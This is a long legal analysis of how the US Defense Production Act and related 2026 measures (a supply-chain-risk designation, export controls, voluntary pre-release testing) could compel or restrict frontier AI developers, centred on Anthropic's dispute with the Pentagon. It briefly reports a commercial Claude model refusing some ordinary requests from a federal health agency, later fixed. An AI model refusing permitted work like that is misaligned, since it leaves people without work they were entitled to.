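A developer that thinks an order is unlawful can refuse it, or comply under protest and sue. A developer that refuses risks prosecution, and the government can ask a court under section 706 (50 U.S.C. 4556) to make it comply. Section 707 gives a developer that complies some protection from liability, even if a court later finds the order invalid. These rules make it safer to comply first, as Bullock expected Anthropic to do. But suing can be expensive, and the U.S. Code bars a company that wins from recovering its court costs from the government.

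To get a temporary restraining order, a company would have to show that it was likely to win, that without the order it would suffer harm that money couldn't repair, and that fairness and the public interest, on balance, favoured it. A cloud company that had to give the Pentagon computing time would receive payment, so it would have trouble showing irreparable harm. A developer that had to hand over model weights would have a much better case, because nobody can reliably take back a copied file. Judges also give weight to military needs. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the Supreme Court lifted restrictions on the Navy's use of sonar in training even though the sonar might harm whales.

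Section 709 (50 U.S.C. 4559) removes some procedural arguments by exempting regulations under the Act from sections 551 to 559 of title 5, the part of the Administrative Procedure Act that governs how agencies make rules. The Act has its own requirement of at least 30 days for public comment, which officials can waive in some circumstances (U.S. Code, *Public participation in rulemaking*, 2016).

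But section 709 doesn't mention sections 701 to 706 of title 5, which let courts set aside agency action that is arbitrary or contrary to law. A developer could therefore still ask a court to review an order from the Commerce Secretary. It couldn't use those sections against the president, who isn't an agency, but it could sue the officials who carried out his order.

How closely a judge would examine the order depends on the legal question. The Act lets the president do what he "deems" necessary, and judges rarely second-guess decisions made under such wording. *Webster v. Doe* (1988) concerned a law that let the head of the CIA dismiss employees whenever he deemed it advisable. The Supreme Court held that judges couldn't review his reasons under the Administrative Procedure Act but could still hear the employee's constitutional claims.

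In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear laws, so judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. A judge would probably still accept the Pentagon's claim that it needs 60,000 accelerators, but would decide independently whether retraining a model counts as "performance" of a contract.

### Informal pressure, from Vietnam to the pandemic

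During the Vietnam War, Eastern Air Lines ordered 99 jets from Douglas Aircraft, which later became part of McDonnell Douglas. Ninety arrived late, and a jury awarded Eastern about $24.6 million. In *Eastern Air Lines, Inc. v. McDonnell Douglas Corporation* (1976), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned the award and ordered a new trial.

McDonnell Douglas blamed the war for most of the delays. Airliners and military aircraft both had DO ratings, so neither took priority over the other. When the Pentagon tried to take the rating away from airliners, the industry objected, and manufacturers agreed to put military orders first without a formal directive. Officials told them one would follow if they resisted.

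The trial judge had told the jury to excuse only delays that formal orders had caused. The appeals court disagreed, calling the Act "a sweeping delegation of power". It found nothing in the Act to stop the government from seeking compliance informally, and held that section 707 protected companies that gave in to informal pressure.

A cloud company that delayed a commercial customer because Pentagon officials insisted on being served first could use this decision in its defence. The decision gives weaker support to the Pentagon's threat to Anthropic, because the judges were deciding who should pay for the delays, not whether the manufacturers could have refused, and because the manufacturers already made the military products.

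In a pandemic case, the Fifth Circuit was less willing to treat informal pressure as an order. Workers who caught COVID-19 at Tyson Foods' meat plants, and the families of workers who died, sued the company. Tyson argued that the cases belonged in federal court because it had kept its plants open on federal instructions, and it relied partly on Trump's April 2020 order under the Act. The Eighth Circuit rejected this argument in *Buljic v. Tyson Foods* (2021), and the Fifth Circuit did the same in *Glenn v. Tyson Foods* (2022), because officials had encouraged Tyson to stay open but hadn't ordered it to.

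These courts were deciding which court should hear the cases, not what section 707 covers. But their reasoning suggests that a developer should get a demand in writing before relying on the Act as a defence.

### Who pays if a compelled model causes harm

From 1964 to 1968, the government used the Act to buy Agent Orange, a herbicide for use in Vietnam, from several chemical companies. One of them, Thompson, had declined to bid. It said the government made it produce the herbicide under threat of fines. Veterans later sued nine manufacturers over illnesses they blamed on dioxin, a toxic by-product. The manufacturers settled for $180 million, of which Thompson paid about $3.1 million and another company, Hercules, about $18.8 million. Both companies asked the government to reimburse them.

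In *Hercules, Inc. v. United States* (1996), the Supreme Court held by six votes to two that section 707 provides "immunity, not indemnity". A company can use it as a defence in court, but the government doesn't have to repay a company that loses or settles. The Court didn't decide which claims the immunity covers. The Justice Department had argued that it covers only claims from customers whose orders the government has displaced. The section's text is much broader and protects "any act or failure to act resulting directly or indirectly from compliance" with an order.

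Suppose the Pentagon compels a developer to remove a model's safeguards, and someone with access then uses the changed model to disable a hospital's computers. If the hospital sues the developer, section 707 would protect it only if the court accepted the broader reading. An Energy Department rule extends similar protection to companies that comply with any "official action". The rule helps companies that obey less formal instructions, but it doesn't settle which claims are covered.

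The developer might also use the *government contractor defence*, which the Supreme Court recognised in *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988). It covers products that follow reasonably precise government specifications, as long as the company warned the government of dangers that only the company knew about. An order to "remove all safeguards" isn't very precise, because the developer's engineers would have to decide how to do it.

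The Justice Department made a similar point about Agent Orange. The government's orders specified the two herbicides in the mixture but didn't mention dioxin, and each manufacturer chose its own production method. The government could likewise blame a retrained model's unexpected behaviour on the developer's training methods.

A developer would be safer with a written promise that the government would cover its losses. The Supreme Court noted that other laws allow such promises to some defence contractors, but refused to infer one from Thompson's unwillingness. Justice Stephen Breyer dissented. He thought the companies should have a chance to prove an implied promise, because they said the government had forced them to take a risk it understood better than they did.

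*Defending the Producers*, an article on compelled manufacturing, describes a separate law that shielded makers of COVID-19 medical devices from injury claims. No equivalent federal law protects AI developers.

The Agent Orange case is also a closer precedent for compelled retraining than the ventilator contracts of 2020, because Thompson was an unwilling supplier and had to follow the military's formula. But Thompson already made herbicides with the same ingredients, and the Supreme Court didn't have to decide whether the compulsion was lawful.

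### The steel seizure and presidential power

If the Act doesn't authorise a demand, the president might claim the power directly from the Constitution. Harry Truman tried this in April 1952, during the Korean War, when he ordered the Commerce Secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The companies sued, and the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, only eight weeks after the seizure.

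The Act still contained its requisition power at the time, but the government admitted that it hadn't met the conditions for using it and called the procedure too cumbersome for the crisis. So the Court treated the seizure as something Congress hadn't authorised. Justice Robert Jackson wrote a separate opinion that courts now use as the main guide to presidential power. He described three situations, which the table lists with examples from AI.

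| What Congress has done | Strength of the president's power | AI demands that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised the action | Greatest | A rated order for cloud computing; a study of how developers protect model weights; an approved voluntary agreement |
| Neither authorised nor prohibited it | Uncertain | Retraining a model, if the Act doesn't cover it |
| Expressly or implicitly opposed it | Weakest | Seizing a developer; setting the price of its services |

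A demand for a model on different terms belongs in the first row if the government is right about "acceptance and performance", and probably in the second if it isn't. A court could put the demand in the third row if it thought Congress had deliberately limited the power to existing terms.

Taking model weights without a contract would probably belong in the third row too, because Congress let the requisition power lapse. The government could argue that letting the power lapse isn't the same as prohibiting requisition. But the *Youngstown* majority gave weight to Congress's 1947 decision not to let the president seize companies in labour disputes, so the lapse would matter.

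A halt is harder to classify. Congress has never voted to prohibit one, so the president could claim to be in the second row, arguing that the Constitution makes him responsible for protecting the country from a dangerous model. Jackson rejected a similar argument about steel, reasoning that the president commands the armed forces, not the country's industries. A court might be more flexible if an attack were imminent, but probably not if the president had only a general worry about future models.

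### Major questions after the tariff decision

Trump lost a more recent case about emergency powers. On 20 February 2026, in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court held that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) didn't let him impose tariffs. A developer could use the major questions doctrine, which appeared in part of that decision, to argue as follows:

1. The executive needs clear authorisation from Congress to use a new power of vast economic and political significance that would transform its role.
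2. Deciding how companies train AI models, or whether they can train them at all, would be such a power.
3. The Act doesn't clearly authorise it.
4. An order to retrain a model or halt a training run is therefore unlawful.

The decision supports the first premise less than its result suggests. Six justices ruled against Trump, but only John Roberts, Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett relied on the doctrine. Elena Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson reached the same result by ordinary methods of reading a statute. Brett Kavanaugh, Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito dissented and, according to Lawfare, would not apply the doctrine to foreign affairs or national security at all. Roberts's group rejected any exception for emergency laws, but it was two votes short of a majority.

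A developer would therefore also need a strong argument from the text, which may be enough to win without the doctrine. Kagan's group thought the words "regulate" and "importation" in IEEPA didn't include a power to tax. It could similarly conclude that "allocate" doesn't include a power to ban.

The second premise is much stronger for some demands than others. Notice & Comment's *Tallying the Votes from Learning Resources*, an analysis of the opinions, argues that most justices would apply the doctrine, if at all, only to a power that is new, transformative and significant. A rated order for computing time would be a routine use of the Act. An order to retrain one company's model would be new, and it would be transformative because it would turn a power to buy products into a power to redesign them, but its economic effects might be modest. A nationwide halt would meet all three conditions.

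The government's best reply is to the third premise. Roberts distinguished IEEPA from a trade law with much broader wording, which the Court had read generously. The Act's allocation power is similarly broad, because it lets the president set whatever "conditions" he thinks necessary. But that trade law also mentions import duties elsewhere in the same section, while the Act doesn't mention stopping research or changing a product's design.

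The Act's history, too, helps the government only with ordinary uses. *Meltdown in the Major Questions Doctrine*, an article in the California Law Review, lists four factors for judging whether authorisation is clear, including whether the executive is using an antiquated law in an unorthodox way. The Act is old but not antiquated, because the government uses it regularly. Using it to halt AI research would still be unorthodox.

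### Compelled speech

A developer could also object to retraining under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech:

1. The government generally can't make people express views they reject.
2. A developer expresses its views through the choices it makes in training a model.
3. An order to remove the model's restrictions would make the developer express different views.
4. The government has no reason strong enough to justify this, or could meet its needs in a less intrusive way.

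Few lawyers dispute the first premise, but the second is the most uncertain. *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) concerned Florida and Texas laws that limited how social media companies could moderate posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back to lower courts, but said that a company engages in expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts in a feed. A developer could argue that deciding which answers a model should refuse to give is a similar editorial choice.

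Two differences weaken the comparison. A feed contains posts that people wrote, while a model generates text that its developer has never seen. Barrett also suggested in a separate opinion that a company might lose protection if it left decisions about content to an AI system, because no human would be choosing what to express. A developer could reply that its staff chose the principles behind the safety training, even if they didn't choose each response. That argument is stronger when the developer deliberately trained the model to refuse to help with surveillance than when a behavior emerged from training by accident.

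Lower courts haven't settled whether AI output is speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida considered a lawsuit against Character.AI by the mother of a 14-year-old boy who had died by suicide after talking to one of the company's chatbots. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words. The judge wasn't prepared to hold at that early stage that they were speech, but she let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech. Her decision doesn't bind other courts.

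Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms but not weights. They rely on *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of State*, in which a mathematician challenged export controls on his encryption software. The courts that ruled for him treated source code, which programmers can read, as a way of communicating ideas. Weights are instructions for a computer, and even experts can't read them as an argument. Even if weights are unprotected, a developer's objection to retraining wouldn't entirely fail, because it would concern what the model must say, not the weights themselves.

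The government has a good reply to the third premise. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), law schools challenged a law that cut federal funding to universities that gave military recruiters less access than other employers. The Supreme Court ruled against them, partly because letting recruiters on campus doesn't suggest that a school agrees with what they say. Similarly, few people would think that Anthropic endorsed whatever a military version of Claude wrote on a classified network, especially after the company had publicly objected. But letting a recruiter into a building is easier to separate from speech than making engineers train a model to give answers they think are wrong.

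On the fourth premise, national security is one of the strongest reasons the government can give, but the government might still have to explain why it couldn't buy a suitable model from another company. The Pentagon's decision to replace Claude would make that harder to explain.

The free speech argument is weaker against other demands. Running a customer's requests first doesn't make a developer express anything, and reporting the size of a data centre usually doesn't either. A demand to report what a developer considers dangerous is easier to challenge, because in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) the Ninth Circuit blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined categories such as hate speech. The California reports were public, though, while section 705 lets companies ask for confidentiality.

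A halt would restrict speech rather than compel it. Mark and Scher think courts would probably allow a rule requiring government approval before a model is released, if the approval process had enough procedural safeguards. They expect courts to be much stricter about a rule that stopped researchers from publishing. The government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety.

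### Taking property

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use. A developer would have to show that it owned something the government took, and that it didn't receive enough for it.

Ownership is the easier part to establish. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property and that the government could owe a pesticide maker compensation for using or disclosing secret test data it had promised to keep confidential. Model weights and unpublished training methods would probably count as property too. *Monsanto* would be especially useful to a developer if officials gave a rival the secrets it had submitted under section 705.

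Whether the government has taken anything depends on the order. Under a rated order for computing time, the buyer pays the regular price, so there is little to compensate. A demand to drop the usage policy leaves the developer with its model and its customers. A demand for a copy of the weights is much closer to a taking, because much of a secret's value comes from keeping others from having it, though the government might argue that the developer still has its own copy. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether compelled production under the Act is a taking. Thompson made that claim in the Agent Orange litigation but abandoned it before the case reached the Court.

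Courts usually measure compensation by what a willing buyer would pay a willing seller, not by what the owner spent. Suppose a developer spent $1 billion to train a model, and a buyer would pay $200 million to use a private copy for a year. If the government took such a copy for a year and kept it secure, a court would probably start from $200 million. If officials gave it to a rival or lost it to hackers, the developer could claim far more, perhaps most of what the model was worth. But hardly anyone sells copies of frontier models, so both sides would have to rely on experts' estimates.

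Two wartime cases show which losses a court might compensate. In *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949), the Army had taken over a laundry for several years, and the Supreme Court held that the owner could claim for the value of its lost customer relationships as well as rent. A developer whose data centre the government took over could make a similar claim. But in *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), the government had taken a steel company's whole output, and the Court awarded nothing to a customer who lost a valuable contract as a result. AI companies that lost rented accelerators to a rated order would probably get nothing either.

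Even a strong takings claim usually wouldn't stop the government, because the Fifth Amendment lets it take property if it has legal authority and pays. A developer that wanted to keep its weights secret would do better to argue that the Act doesn't authorise the demand.

### Delegation without a standard

Only Congress can make federal laws. It can let the president fill in the details, but it has to give him an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Act lets the president allocate anything in any way he thinks will promote the national defense. A developer could argue that this sets no real limit on him and so gives away Congress's power to make law.

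This argument is the least likely of the four to succeed. The Supreme Court struck down laws for this reason only in 1935, and has since upheld many that were similarly vague. In *Yakus v. United States* (1944), it upheld a wartime law under which an official had to set "fair and equitable" prices. In June 2025, it rejected a similar challenge to a fund that subsidises telephone and internet services.

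Congress also gave the president more guidance than the argument implies. The findings in section 2 of the U.S. Code (2023) version of the Act refer to diverting materials and facilities from ordinary use when defence needs "cannot otherwise be satisfied in a timely fashion". Under the same section, officials should consider efficiency and competition. A court could use these passages to uphold the allocation power, though they also support reading it narrowly.

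The justices may become stricter about delegation. The Volokh Conspiracy's *How Should The Non-Delegation Doctrine and the Major Question Doctrine Apply* (2026) notes that Thomas used his dissent in the tariff case to examine how the limit on delegation should apply to different powers of Congress. He would give Congress more freedom to delegate power over foreign trade than power over private rights at home. An order that threatens an American developer with prosecution is closer to the second kind of power. Even so, a court worried about delegation would probably read the Act narrowly rather than strike it down, because the Pentagon relies on it for almost every weapon it buys.

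### How the six demands compare

The table ranks the opening section's demands from most to least likely to survive in court, assuming that Congress keeps the Act in force and officials follow the required procedures.

| Demand | Legal strength | Main reason | Where the judgement is uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Joint research | Very strong | Section 708 expressly allows it, and companies can refuse | Whether an agreement to slow training serves the national defense |
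| 2. Computing power | Strong for rated orders to companies that sell it | The text is clear, and agencies rate orders routinely | How much the government could take by allocation, especially from private data centres |
| 3. Safety data | Strong for existing records | Section 705 is broad and changes no product | Whether regular reports amount to regulation, and whether the government can require new tests |
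| 4. A model on different terms | Uncertain, probably below even | The product exists, but Commerce's rules protect a supplier's regular terms | Whether Commerce can override those terms |
| 5. A retrained model | Weak | It is probably a new product, and the speech objection is serious | How closely it resembles custom work the developer already does |
| 6. A halt | Very weak without a real shortage | Stopping a run doesn't supply anything to a defence programme | Whether a court would defer to the president if the model posed an immediate threat |

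The order of the second and third demands is debatable. Asking for records is less intrusive than taking computing time. But the government has to connect a safety report to its work under the Act, while the purpose of a military computing order is obvious. If the government asked only about the size and location of data centres, the third demand would be at least as strong as the second.

The gap between the fourth and fifth demands is more certain. A court could order Anthropic to accept different terms without deciding whether the Act covers new products or whether training is speech. It would probably have to rule for the government on both questions to uphold compelled retraining.

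A halt to training comes last because the government would usually want one when no defence programme needed the accelerators. If a programme really did need them, the last two could switch places, since an allocation order that ended a training run would then be easier to defend than an order to retrain a model.

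## Why research is harder to direct than production, and which other powers are used

The government can win a lawsuit over research and still not get the research, because the developer has to produce something that may not exist yet, with staff who are free to leave. A rated order for computing is easier to enforce because the cloud company has to provide a known number of accelerators for a known number of days, and anyone can check whether it did. In 2026 the government used other laws against frontier developers. Those laws let it exclude a company or hold back a model, but not order research.

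### Ordering something nobody has made

A rated order needs a delivery date and a price in line with comparable orders. This works well only if somebody knows what the product is, how long it takes to make and what it usually costs. Suppose the Pentagon orders a version of Claude that never misleads its operators, for delivery on 1 June. No developer knows how to build one, and there is no comparable sale to set the price. Even if Anthropic delivered a model on time that passed every existing test for deception, nobody could be sure the model met the order's terms.

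DPAS leaves some room for open-ended work. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Elements of a rated order* allows some long-term contracts to carry a rating without a delivery date, as long as the buyer places individual orders with dates under them. If a research contract qualified, the Pentagon could sign one for two years, order a piece of work every quarter, and pay the developer for reaching agreed milestones, such as cutting a model's error rate on satellite images from 10 to 5 per cent.

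The government can also fund such work without the Act. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025 to integrate AI across the department. Anthropic had supplied Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users, since March 2025.

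Milestones work for problems where both sides can measure progress and have some idea how to make it. They work much less well for a question like how to control AI systems far more capable than people, because researchers don't agree on what test a solution would have to pass. A developer with a quarterly target also has a reason to choose a method that reliably improves the score over a riskier one that might solve the problem.

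### Researchers can leave

If a welder leaves a shipyard, another welder can work from the same drawings. A researcher who leaves an AI developer may take knowledge that nobody has written down, and a competitor would probably be glad to hire them. The Act gives the government no way to prevent the move, since a rated order binds the company and not its employees.

There is some evidence of how researchers might react. On 13 March 2026, employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting their competitor Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Opposition to the Pentagon therefore extended beyond Anthropic's staff. But signing a brief is a much smaller sacrifice than resigning, and the brief doesn't show how many people would have left rather than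 retrain Claude.

Anthropic argued in court that dropping its limits "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". People who joined for that purpose are probably more likely than most to quit over an order to drop them. But retraining a model to stop refusing certain requests might need only a small team, and Anthropic might find enough people who didn't object. Resignations would do more damage to a long research programme, which depends on many people's ideas.

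### Poor work is hard to prove

In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's requests. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that the agency thought the company had introduced the limits maliciously or even negligently.

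If Anthropic retrained a model under orders and the model still refused the same requests, prosecutors would have to prove that the engineers had left the refusals in on purpose, when an honest mistake would be just as plausible. The government conceded in court that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, meaning one whose inner workings people can't readily inspect. That opacity would also keep officials from inspecting a retrained model to see how hard the engineers had tried.

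How easily the government could check compliance depends on the order. If the Pentagon wanted Claude to stop refusing certain requests, testers could send it a thousand of them and count the refusals. An order to build the best model Anthropic could would be harder to check, because testers would have nothing to compare the result with, and even the engineers might not know whether they could have done better.

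The penalties in section 103 of the Act are also small for a company of Anthropic's size. The U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* sets them at up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it sold shares to the public in November 2026, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026), a Romanian news report.

But executives can't treat a prison term as a business expense, and section 103 applies to "any person", so prosecutors could charge whoever decided to refuse. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Violations, penalties, and remedies* also lets the government seek an injunction, and a company that disobeyed one would risk contempt penalties that section 103 doesn't cap. A developer that accepts the order and does mediocre work takes much less risk than one that openly refuses.

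### Would developers comply anyway?

These difficulties matter less if developers usually do what the government wants. Most suppliers have commercial and patriotic reasons to cooperate, as General Motors did with ventilators in 2020. Two frontier developers also complied quickly in June 2026. Anthropic switched off its two most advanced models after receiving an export-control directive, and OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

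But the two developers only had to withhold a model, which a company can do quickly and outsiders can easily check. Neither had to invent anything, so their compliance is weak evidence that a reluctant developer would do good research under orders.

The Pentagon appears to want some AI capacity of its own rather than depend entirely on private companies. The administration requested $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure for fiscal year 2027, MeriTalk reported. At the price of about $45,000 per accelerator that Berg and Ho used, this would buy roughly a million Nvidia H100s if none of the money went to buildings or electricity. The government could then run large projects without displacing commercial customers, but it would still need people with the expertise to use the hardware.

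The administration wanted Congress to provide the money through budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate approve spending by a simple majority. House appropriators called that strategy "risky and uncoordinated".

### What the government used in 2026

| Action | Legal basis | Effect on developers | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply chain risk designation, March | 10 U.S.C. 3252 and 41 U.S.C. 4713 | Excluded Anthropic's products from Pentagon systems and from contractors' work for the Pentagon | A California court set aside the section 3252 designation; the section 4713 designation is in force, and Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |
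| Export controls, 12 June | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Made Anthropic withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 | Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access on 1 July |
| Pre-release testing, June | Executive order | Invites developers to let the government test models early | Still voluntary on paper |

### Excluding Anthropic as a supply chain risk

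Congress wrote both designation laws to protect government systems from suppliers that might compromise them. Section 3252 concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. Section 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), covers "any person" who may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, 2026). Before Anthropic's designation, the only publicly reported use of either law was against Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity firm with reported Russian ties (Endrias and Rozenshtein, *Pentagon's Anthropic Designation Won't Survive First Contact with Legal System*, 2026).

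On 3 March Hegseth made a formal determination under FASCSA. The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered Anthropic's products removed from its systems within 180 days and prohibited contractors from using them in Pentagon work.

Hegseth had gone much further on 27 February, announcing that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. Amazon and Google, both large Pentagon contractors, provide Anthropic's cloud computing. Endrias and Rozenshtein warned that Anthropic would lose the compute it needs to operate. Such a boycott could have halted its training runs even though no defence programme needed the compute, whereas an allocation order under the Act probably couldn't.

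#### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic had to sue in two places because the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, hears challenges under FASCSA directly. On 8 April that court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing how the Pentagon gets AI during a war. A court could respond the same way if a developer asked it to suspend a wartime order under the Defense Production Act.

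On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims in the California case. Lin held that section 3252 authorised neither the designation nor the boycott, that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it, and that it should have heard the company first. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act never became an order, but it was evidence against him in this case, for the same reason that Amodei had called the two threats contradictory.

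The D.C. Circuit upheld Anthropic's FASCSA designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that "manipulate" doesn't require a bad motive, so training Claude to refuse certain tasks could count as manipulation. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes his concern that a defence system using Claude might "fail to engage" as expected.

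The evidence for this concern is mixed. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's commentary *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic had already resolved the refusals the judges cited, and that the government no longer claimed the company could alter Claude Gov after delivery. Lin also found that Anthropic had no technical way to enforce its usage policy for the Pentagon. But Anthropic trains each new version, so the Pentagon could reasonably worry about what the next one would refuse to do.

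In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from a Trump-aligned think tank, Thayer (2026) argued that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason for the Pentagon to choose another supplier, which Lin agreed it could do, but a weaker reason to label the company a security risk.

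Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented in the D.C. Circuit, objecting that a contractor would now have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk such a designation. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether the majority's reasoning would also cover a cloud company that threatened to cut off service because the government hadn't paid its bills.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are not many to generalise from. There is no public sign yet of a decision.

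#### Compared with an order under the Act

The designation let the Pentagon exclude Anthropic from other companies' defence work, which the Act doesn't provide for, and showed other developers what could happen if they refused. It did not give the Pentagon an unrestricted Claude. If the D.C. Circuit's ruling stands, the government can exclude a company because of safety training that the Act probably doesn't let it remove.

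An order under the Act would have been more open. Officials would have had to specify what they wanted and pay for it, and section 707 would have given Anthropic some protection from liability.

Anthropic also had few procedural protections. Section 3252 gives a company no notice and no chance to respond. FASCSA normally gives 30 days' notice, but Hegseth bypassed this by declaring an urgent national security interest. The Pentagon then allowed 180 days for the removal. The D.C. Circuit accepted that the matter was urgent because war with Iran began within days of the dispute, and it noted that Anthropic could respond afterwards.

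Seventeen former national security officials, including Avril Haines and Susan Rice, argued in an October filing that Hegseth made his decision before finding reasons for it. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* also reports their warning that developers will be reluctant to build safeguards if the Pentagon can punish them for any it dislikes.

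### Withdrawing two models through export controls

On 12 June, Anthropic received a directive to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. It covered the company's own foreign employees and did not explain the security concern in detail, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationalities in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans.

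Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick relied on a provision of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*. He used an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it needs a licence. Just Security says Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

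An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog questions whether this fits AI models. Under the export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner can count as an export. But Lutnick restricted the models rather than particular outputs, and Commerce has previously said that potential access isn't a release. The essay suggests that Commerce could, in principle, have put the models on its list of controlled items instead. There is no public sign that a court tested Lutnick's approach before he lifted the controls.

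The Defense Production Act gives the government no comparable way to withdraw a finished model within hours. The letter left Anthropic free to train its next model, but research on Fable and Mythos would have been harder without the company's foreign staff.

When Lutnick lifted the controls, he wrote that Anthropic had agreed to address security risks in the two models, report malicious activity, and work with the government on standards and releases for future models. The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter. Commerce could have used section 705 to demand reports of malicious activity more openly, but not to get a say in future releases.

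The government published neither the order nor its reasons at the time. S&P Global reports that Kessler, the Commerce under secretary in charge of export controls, told Congress that the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He would not confirm or deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House about the models' safeguards. Without seeing the evaluation, outsiders can't tell whether the danger justified the order.

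Anthropic would also have had trouble getting a judge to examine the evidence, because the Export Control Reform Act (50 U.S.C. 4821) exempts most decisions made under it from judicial review under the Administrative Procedure Act. The Defense Production Act has no such exemption.

Anthropic did not object to the government having this kind of power, but it wanted a statutory process for blocking unsafe models that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts" (quoted in EIN Presswire, *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5*, 2026).

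### Testing models before release

Trump's June order on voluntary testing lets developers give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare. Early access could be more useful than a report under section 705, because officials can test the model themselves instead of relying on the developer's results. The developer also has time to fix problems before release.

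Formally, the government can't make a developer take part or wait for approval, but OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners when the government asked. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who supported extensive testing but added, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers." Lawfare described the result as a de facto licensing system.

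A developer may reasonably prefer an informal delay to an export-control letter. But The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November, so the public can't judge what a model has to pass or how officials choose the first customers. Commerce's 2024 proposal under section 705 was much more open, with published thresholds, deadlines and a chance for the public to comment. It would not have let officials delay a launch, but they may not need that power under the voluntary framework, and a developer that disagrees with them has no formal decision to appeal.

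## How Congress limits the Act and may change it

Most of the Act expires on a fixed date under section 717, its sunset clause, and since 2025 Congress has extended that date by only a few months at a time. A House committee has approved a bill that would renew the Act until 2031 and change several of the powers that matter for AI. The bill doesn't settle whether the government can order a product that a company doesn't already supply.

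### A run of short extensions

In 2018 Congress renewed the expiring parts of the Act until 30 September 2025. Most of the Act then lapsed until November 2025, when a stopgap funding law revived it until 30 January 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). Another extension ran to 30 September 2026. One sentence in a later stopgap law, whose text appears in the Congressional Record (2026), changes that date to 11 December 2026. Trump signed that law on 2 September, according to IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline With Iran War Funding Limits*.

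As of 5 December, Congress had not passed a further extension. The Senate majority leader, John Thune, took the first procedural step on 3 December towards a bill that would combine stopgap funding with other measures, but he had not released its text (Richman, 2026, *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA*). The White House has suggested funding the government until 31 March (CBS News, *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown*). Representative Joe Courtney, a Democrat, also expects stopgap funding to extend into March (Defense Daily, *Courtney Sees CR Extending Into March With Defense Increase Over FY ‘26*).

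New funding wouldn't renew the Act unless Congress also changed the expiration date in section 717. Congress changed that date in the stopgap laws of November 2025 and September 2026, so it will probably do so again if it passes another stopgap. But it might not pass one in time, because some Democrats won't support a stopgap unless it restricts spending on the war with Iran, a dispute unrelated to the Act.

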